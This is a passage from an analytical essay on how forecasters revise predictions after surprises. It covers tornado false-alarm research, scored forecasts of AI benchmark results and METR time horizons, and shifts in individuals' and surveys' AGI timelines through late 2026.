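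Both sides of the debate over false alarms can cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants were less likely to follow the advice when false alarms rose from 64% to 68% of recommendations, a moderate effect. Lim and colleagues cite the finding that lowering the ratio did not significantly improve compliance. If both findings hold, a forecaster who issues more false alarms can lose trust and may not regain it by issuing fewer. This would be a kind of hysteresis in public trust, and a reason to doubt that raising the warning threshold after a disaster will restore it.

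Studies of flood warnings in Japan disagree in the same way. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found more deaths, injuries and property losses in the 2018 floods where the false-alarm ratio was higher. But they knew the ratio only for whole prefectures, so the 127 municipalities they studied share four values, and they estimated it from the same floods. Any other difference between the four prefectures could produce the pattern. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 people after a tropical storm and found that those who thought false alarms were common were about as likely as others to protect themselves. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed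 997 people elsewhere in Japan and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate.

| Study | Effect of the actual false-alarm ratio | Effect of the ratio people perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter, US tornadoes | More deaths and injuries | Not studied |
| Trainor and colleagues, US tornadoes | Less protective action | None found |
| Lim and colleagues, US tornadoes | None found | More protective action |
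| Kotani and colleagues, Japanese floods | More deaths, injuries and losses | Not studied |
| Matsuda and colleagues, Japanese floods | Not studied | None found |
| Watanabe and colleagues, Japanese floods | No link to the perceived ratio | Less evacuation |

The evidence favors a modest effect of false alarms on people's response to warnings, with a good deal of doubt about how it works. A modest effect would probably not justify the higher warning threshold introduced in 2012. Suppose half the people in a tornado's path act on a warning. If 66 of 100 tornadoes are warned in advance, 33% of the people at risk act in time. The higher threshold lowers the false-alarm ratio by 6 or 7 points. That would raise the share who respond from 50% to about 53% by Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, or to about 58% by their larger estimate for taking shelter. But the higher threshold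 also reduces the number of tornadoes warned in advance to 51, so only 27% to 30% of the people at risk would act in time.

This calculation exaggerates the loss because it treats all tornadoes alike, whereas forecasters still warned of most of the strong ones. Simmons and Sutter concluded that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, so the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to give longer warnings, or the reverse. By their figures, the shift after Joplin had little effect on the number of deaths, and only better detection of tornadoes would have reduced it.

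## Forecasts of AI capabilities that have been scored

People who forecast AI capabilities get far less feedback than weather forecasters. Most resolved questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to compare AI models, and a typical question asks for the best score a year or more ahead. A few groups asked again after a bad miss, so we can see whether the next forecasts were too high, too low or about right.

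Before 2021, forecasters did not clearly tend to underestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* reviews questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. It cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress.

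### The Hypermind contests

In August 2021, Berkeley machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would have on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether models could recognize images altered to fool them and identify actions in short videos.

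Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, where the best score reached about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. Their forecasts were slightly too low for video recognition and slightly too high for recognition of altered images.

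Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which explains part of the miss. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought it 40% likely that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. But he was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a 2026 MATH forecast with no limit on the range. Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

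The forecast error also depended on the deadline. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* points out that Minerva's developers published their result on June 29, 2022, one day before the deadline, and that the previous best published score was about 7%. With a deadline two days earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters had expected only 52% by June 2025, so their forecast put Minerva's level of performance about three years too late, whatever the deadline. In 2021, Steinhardt doubted that even the top of his own range for 2025 would include 50%.

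In the summer of 2022, forecasters who knew about the miss predicted the scores for June 2023:

| Benchmark | Best score, June 2022 | Hypermind median | Metaculus median | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 64.1% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 72.5% | about 83% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's forecasters were too low again. In 2021 they forecast a best score of 52% on MATH for 2025. A best score never falls, so their forecast for 2023 can't sensibly have been higher than that. They had therefore raised their 2023 forecast by at least 12 points, and the actual score was still about 5 points higher. On MMLU they expected a gain of 5 points, and the actual gain was 19.

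The MMLU forecast looked too low even then. Minerva scored about 75% on MMLU's science and math questions, which make up a third of the benchmark. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the record for the whole benchmark, scored 54.9% on them. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt calculated that a model that matched Minerva on those questions and Chinchilla on the rest would score 74.2%, already above Hypermind's median forecast for a year later. This is some of the best evidence of underreaction in the record of AI forecasts, because it doesn't depend on hindsight. Anchoring is a possible cause. A contestant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) suspected that Hypermind's charts, which plotted the current scores, had led less informed forecasters to make lower forecasts. Another commenter wondered whether some forecasts were a year old and nobody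 had updated them.

Metaculus's forecasters overestimated the MATH result by about 4 points and underestimated the MMLU result by about 3. Steinhardt's forecasts were similar, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had gone from doubting that 50% on MATH was possible by 2025 to expecting about 73% by 2023, and this very large revision was about right.

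He reached his forecasts by working through the problem with his research group for an hour. MATH scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would have taken them to 85% in a year. Scores on other benchmarks had usually jumped at first and then slowed, so he assumed 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%. He also listed specific improvements that researchers could still make. A year later, he found that the list covered most of the sources of progress, but he had forgotten that larger models also train on more data. For MMLU, he assumed 75% of the old pace and forecast 83%. Assuming no slowdown would have given 89%, which was slightly closer to the result.

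*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The conclusion about researchers rests on thin evidence, much of it Steinhardt's two forecasts, and conflicts with a survey of machine learning experts that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in mid-2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, those experts expected AI to need years to write a high school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

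### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. The participants also estimated the risk of human extinction, which the next section covers.

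By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension, and the last row is about the world's leading mathematics competition for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
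|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the figures in each column gives about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favor. This calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, but better language models caused all of them. If the Olympiad result had guaranteed the first three outcomes, the ratio would be 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7. The true ratio is probably between these, so the experts did better on AI, though by much less than four wins out of four suggests.

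Their advantage may partly reflect optimism about technology in general. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but they were less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did worse than a rule that extended the current trend.

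Some participants tried to learn from the Hypermind miss. One cited the result of 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024, made around July 2022, had a 95th percentile of 55%, apparently because many had missed the news about Minerva. They raised their forecasts substantially during the tournament, but their final forecasts still gave the eventual result a probability of 9.3%.

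Discussion may not always have helped. Experts' first forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030 were much higher than superforecasters'. After the debate, experts lowered their forecasts, while superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The final medians were about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The question doesn't resolve until 2030, so it is too early to score. If the experts' first forecasts were nearer the truth, their revision was an error caused by listening to colleagues rather than by misreading a surprise.

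### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, surveyed 421 people about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents expected faster progress than most experts do. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far above its predecessors on several benchmarks.

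The last column of the table compares the median respondent's expected gain after o3 with the actual gain. RE-Bench tests machine learning research, SWE-Bench Verified tests fixes to real software, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests computer use and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics.

| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
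|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. On average, the respondents' 80% intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result about 81% of the time, so their uncertainty was about right. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third overall. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

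Forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified were too high because some forecasters saw a score above 70% and expected it to rise quickly to around 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had. Epoch AI thought their arguments were good and was puzzled that they failed. Together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems, so a single model could have come closer to the forecast. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters as a group should not revise their views much because of this miss.

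The FrontierMath forecasts come closest in this record to a before-and-after test of a surprise. The best score was 2% until o3 raised it to about 25%. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterward was about 10% above it. The news moved the median by about 40% of the final score, so roughly a quarter of the movement was overshoot. This gives an error-on-revision coefficient of about −0.25, close to the figures for individual economists.

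That estimate is rough because different people answered before and after. The survey's figure for o3 also came from OpenAI's own tests, while the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, where o3 scored no more than about 19%. Some of the excess therefore came from a starting figure that was too high. The reviewer at Epoch AI, who in May 2025 had thought even 75% by the end of the year was reasonable, still listed updating too much on o3 as one of his mistakes.

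Respondents did worse on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old starting figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss, and faster growth than expected accounts for the rest.

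Some prominent forecasts for 2025 were too high. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario *AI 2027* required a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was 75%. Another commenter pointed to an even larger gap on the time horizon, METR's measure of task length.

### METR's time horizon and the LEAP panel

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long human experts take on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to that time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% and 80% horizons as the task lengths at which the curve gives a 50% and an 80% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on short tasks.

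When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The commenter had read the line in *AI 2027* as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was similarly disappointed. He had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might bring a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, but this was a smaller speedup than those arguments implied.

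In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after the previous record holder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year left. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour estimate alone was weak evidence that her forecast was too low. Later results have supported her judgment.

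Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The institute reported that on May 8, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

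The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double about every 7 months, close to Greenblatt's figure for the whole period before 2025. They expected an even slower pace later, with a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of 8 hours. That would mean little more than one doubling in the three or four years after 2026. The superforecasters said 2028.

METR published a new version of its time horizon measure on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks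 that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

If the 50% horizon is now a 40-hour working week, it matches Cotra's 80th percentile a month before her forecast falls due. Comparing it with the LEAP forecast requires a rough conversion to the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would put today's 80% horizon at about 7 hours. Doubling every four months from the May figure would put it at about 10 hours. Both estimates are at least twice the experts' median for the end of 2026 and close to the 8 hours they expected around 2030.

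A forecast can underestimate progress on a benchmark and still overestimate how much useful work models can do. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared *AI 2027* with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The tasks that models complete with 80% success were more than 100 times as long in the scenario as in the companies' data. Company work is much messier than METR's tasks, so this comparison doesn't show that the LEAP panel was right about the benchmark.

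### The direction of the errors

The table lists the next forecasts after each surprise. Every row follows a score that was higher than expected, except the sixth, which follows a lower one.

| Surprise | Next forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH reaches 50.3%, June 2022 | Hypermind, MATH in 2023 | Too low by 5.5 points |
| Same | Metaculus, MATH in 2023 | Too high by about 4 points |
| MMLU reaches 67.5%, 2022 | Hypermind, MMLU in 2023 | Too low by 14 points |
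| Same | Metaculus, MMLU in 2023 | Too low by about 3 points |
| Both of these | Tournament superforecasters, four AI outcomes | Too low on all four |
| GPT-5 falls short of the fastest forecasts, August 2025 | Cotra, 50% horizon for the end of 2026 | Too low |
| o3 reaches about 25% on FrontierMath, December 2024 | AI Digest respondents, end of 2025 | Too high by about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reaches about 12 hours, February 2026 | LEAP, 80% horizon for the end of 2026 | Too low, probably by half or more |

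Forecasts made after a surprise were too low more often than too high, and the two that were too high were only slightly off. Several rows in the table share a cause, so it contains perhaps three or four independent surprises. The pattern fits the laboratory finding that people underreact to strong news, but much of it could have other causes.

One possible explanation is that people extend a curve as if it were a straight line. The best 80% time horizon rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to 90 minutes in April 2026, with almost as much time left until the end of 2026. Adding another 65 minutes gives 2.6 hours, while multiplying by 3.6 again gives 5.4 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was closer to the straight-line estimate. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

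The trend itself also changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have been too low even without anchoring on her own earlier forecasts. The LEAP panelists had less excuse, because the faster pace was public by the time they answered. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, had put growth in time horizons at ten times a year, up from three times before 2024. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth means a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports for November, so the slowdown hadn't come by then.

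Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who knew this in 2025 could reasonably have expected growth in time horizons to slow, but it did not.

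The wording of questions can bias forecasts in either direction. Outdated starting figures made the revenue forecasts too low, and a generous starting figure helped make the FrontierMath forecasts too high. Forecast errors also depend on which results count. A version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH soon after the June 2023 deadline, already above Metaculus's 2022 median of 83% for June 2024. Commenters on Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether a score with such tools should count.

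Saturation, when the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark's problems, cannot explain why forecasts were too low. A score near its ceiling has little room to exceed a forecast, and on SWE-Bench Verified the forecasters who expected scores to approach the ceiling quickly guessed too high. Saturation does make results noisier. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Earlier that year, correcting one modeling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% error is much smaller than the gap between 3.4 and 7 hours.

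The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Researchers build benchmarks out of problems that current models fail, and AI companies then train their models to do better on them, so early scores tend to jump. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had used such cases as a base rate in 2021 would have given a 50% score on MATH a real chance. This selection can't explain the revenue miss, because nobody chose the revenue question on the grounds that AI companies were failing at it.

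## Forecasts of AGI dates and AI catastrophe after releases and incidents

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI or of an AI catastrophe yet, so we can judge them only by how they change over time. A few people have each published a long series of AGI dates, and those dates have moved by years, both earlier and later. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe have hardly changed, but most of them come from different groups that each answered only once.

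### How individuals moved their AGI dates

The FutureSearch chart covers people who had given at least two AGI forecasts with specific dates and some indication of their uncertainty. Their dates generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, did not move his date earlier in 2023 or 2024. In 2025, the dates given by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later, as did the combined forecast on Metaculus. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, moved his date earlier that year.

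The chart's creator lists several weaknesses. Forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definition between forecasts. The chart treats a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work as roughly equivalent, although AI could write all software years before it did all remote work. Its creator had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges, and rounded the time of each forecast to 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 or April 2026. Forecasts made just before and just after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 could therefore appear at the same point, so the chart can't show which releases people reacted to.

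The record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts is more detailed, because the AI Futures Project has published their median AGI dates from 2018 onward, along with the reasons they remember for them. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Who | Median AGI date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2060 to 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
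| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2029 to 2027 | He had joined OpenAI |
| January to December 2024 | Lifland | 2050 to 2038, 2035, then 2032 | GPT-4, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner, strong RE-Bench scores, early results from the *AI 2027* model |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | The finished *AI 2027* model |
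| July to November 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033, then 2035 | Corrections to that model, evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down, results from the new model |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029, then end of 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6, sales of AI coding tools |
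| August 2026 | Both | Slightly earlier | New extrapolations from programmers' speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Both | Much earlier | METR's report on Anthropic |

The oldest entries, which the table leaves out, are weaker evidence. Kokotajlo's median seems to fall from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but part of that drop comes from comparing forecasts of different events. The 2050 figure is reconstructed from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the 2030 figure was his date for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

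Lifland's reaction to the MATH and MMLU results looks too small in hindsight. He raised his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% in 2021 to about 20% after the results, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, or roughly 50% by 2036, which implies a further ratio of about 4. He moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2022 and April 2025, as would be expected if he were underreacting. His whole record is less clear. Leaving out the slight change of August 2026, his revisions reversed direction at two of eight opportunities, and two or fewer reversals would happen about 14% of the time if continuing and reversing were equally likely. Lifland partly attributes his 2024 change to spending time around people with earlier dates, so he may have been absorbing their views gradually rather than underreacting to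 the news.

The move to later dates in 2025 is a better candidate for overcorrection, because the forecasters had written down a detailed prediction and could measure how far progress had fallen behind it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, a delay of about a year to a year and a half. But between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median later by about two and a half years.

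Some of the extra year was reasonable, since both men also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The rest may have been an overcorrection. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and Kokotajlo had already reversed a year and a half of the delay. Other forecasts from the period support this reading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders. Todd counts himself among those who were too slow, though he was the only person in the chart who had moved his forecast to an earlier date in 2025.

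The same surprise can affect people's AGI dates differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can also expect AGI late because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work. Mechanize and Lifland disagree centrally about this. A high score should move her date much less than that of someone who trusts benchmarks. The effect also depends on the initial forecast. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, that is slower than expected for someone who had put 50% on AGI by 2027, but a good reason to move earlier for someone who had put 5% on it.

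Kokotajlo's swings in 2026 were also small relative to his uncertainty. In December 2025 he put half his probability before 2031 and about 6% after 2050, which implies a variance of at least 21 (a standard deviation of at least 4.6 years). If the November revision took his median to late 2027, his two large revisions of 2026 were about 1.5 and 1.7 years, and their squares add up to about 5. The variance rule for dates would therefore have allowed much larger swings. The comparison is rough because he published medians, not means.

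### The revision of November 2026

METR spent time inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

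Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this corresponded to a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

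To get new dates from the old model, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In the median of these, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because a gradual rise implies slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

A filter of this kind can overcorrect if it keeps only futures where the speedup is close to 1.7, because that treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster's model put the speedup at 1.25 times, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and METR's estimate could easily be off by a quarter in either direction. If the errors in the model and the estimate both follow bell curves on a ratio scale, her best estimate after the report is about 1.4. The model's prediction still deserves weight, because a noisy estimate is more likely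 than usual to be wrong when it disagrees with a good model.

The estimate may also be noisy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's reading of documents they can't see, and by the logic of Noor and Yang's theory, less trust justifies a smaller revision.

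The argument for a large revision is that a surprise can give a forecaster reason to doubt her model. Suppose she gave 90% weight to a model in which such a large speedup had a 4% chance, and 10% to an alternative in which it had a 40% chance. If she accepts that the speedup happened, Bayes' rule raises the alternative's weight to 0.04/0.076, or about 53%. If the old model centers on 2029 and the alternative on 2027, her average date moves about ten months earlier, even if she changes nothing within either model. How far she should move depends on how much weight she gave the alternative beforehand, which forecasters rarely write down.

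Dates forecast from exponential growth are also sensitive to small corrections in the inputs. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies about 2 times as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to a speedup of about 20. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and ends around May 2028. If the speedup was already 3 and the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the same calculation takes 11 months and ends in July 2027. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty about those inputs, since the staff themselves reported a speedup of 4.

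Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion, whereas British pollsters in 2019 could recalculate old polls and see which adjustment had caused the error. A forecaster at the AI safety organization Redwood Research did find a specific mistake. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that the forecaster had expected models to handle software tasks about 4 times as long as METR's tasks when the results were easy and inexpensive to check, but the factor now seems to be about 20. On tasks chosen at random from the work of AI companies, models manage only a half or a third of the length they manage on METR's tasks. A surprise of this kind should move an AGI date only to the extent that AI research consists of work that is easy to check.

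Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes shows how a past miss can keep affecting forecasts. After finding errors in the *AI 2027* model, he was glad that he had set his own date later than its output. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he again set his date for automated coding later than the new model's, though by less, because the new model was better tested. The adjustment is reasonable because AGI can't arrive in the past, so extra uncertainty stretches a forecast mostly toward later dates. But the next surprise was in the opposite direction. The same update acknowledges that the forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Three methods of extrapolation had given Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him a little more confident, but he had supplied the inputs to all three.

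Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that some people were overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the probability of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many of the revisions should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace. Anyone who had believed the companies would have expected roughly what METR reported, so the report gave them little reason to revise their forecasts (its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

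This complicates the definition of overcorrection. Someone who ignored good evidence from May to October and then moved her forecast by two years in November has revised it by more than November's evidence warrants, but she may have ended in the right place. Mowshowitz's advice amounts to judging the new forecast against all the evidence, which makes the size of the jump a poor measure of overcorrection.

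### Surveys that repeat a question

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine learning venues. It asked when they expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. The median forecast was about 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the researchers' median for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

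Shifts of 13 and 48 years sound very different, but they are nearly the same change:

| Milestone | Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 | Implied chance per year, 2022 | Implied chance per year, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 38 | 24 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| All labor automated | 142 | 93 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The last two columns assume that the milestone is equally likely to arrive in every remaining year. In both rows the wait shortened by about a third, and the yearly chance rose by a factor of about 1.5. The arrival of machines that write fluent essays, years earlier than expected, could easily justify an increase that large. Given how fast capabilities have risen since, the revision was probably too small.

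However, the surveys don't show that any individual revised their forecast. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, from a wider set of conferences and journals than the 738 in 2022, so some of the change may come from who answered. AI Impacts kept the main questions the same, so wording cannot explain the change. But asking about the same milestone in different ways shifts the answers by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole change between the surveys, which shows that respondents are not firmly committed to these dates. In 2023 they also put the two milestones in the table 69 years apart, although the two should arrive close together, because a machine that outperforms people at every task could do every job.

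Metaculus avoids the wording problem by keeping the same question open for years, but anyone can join or leave. Its AGI forecasts have gone from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even under definitions that require robotics. New members may account for an unknown part of that change.

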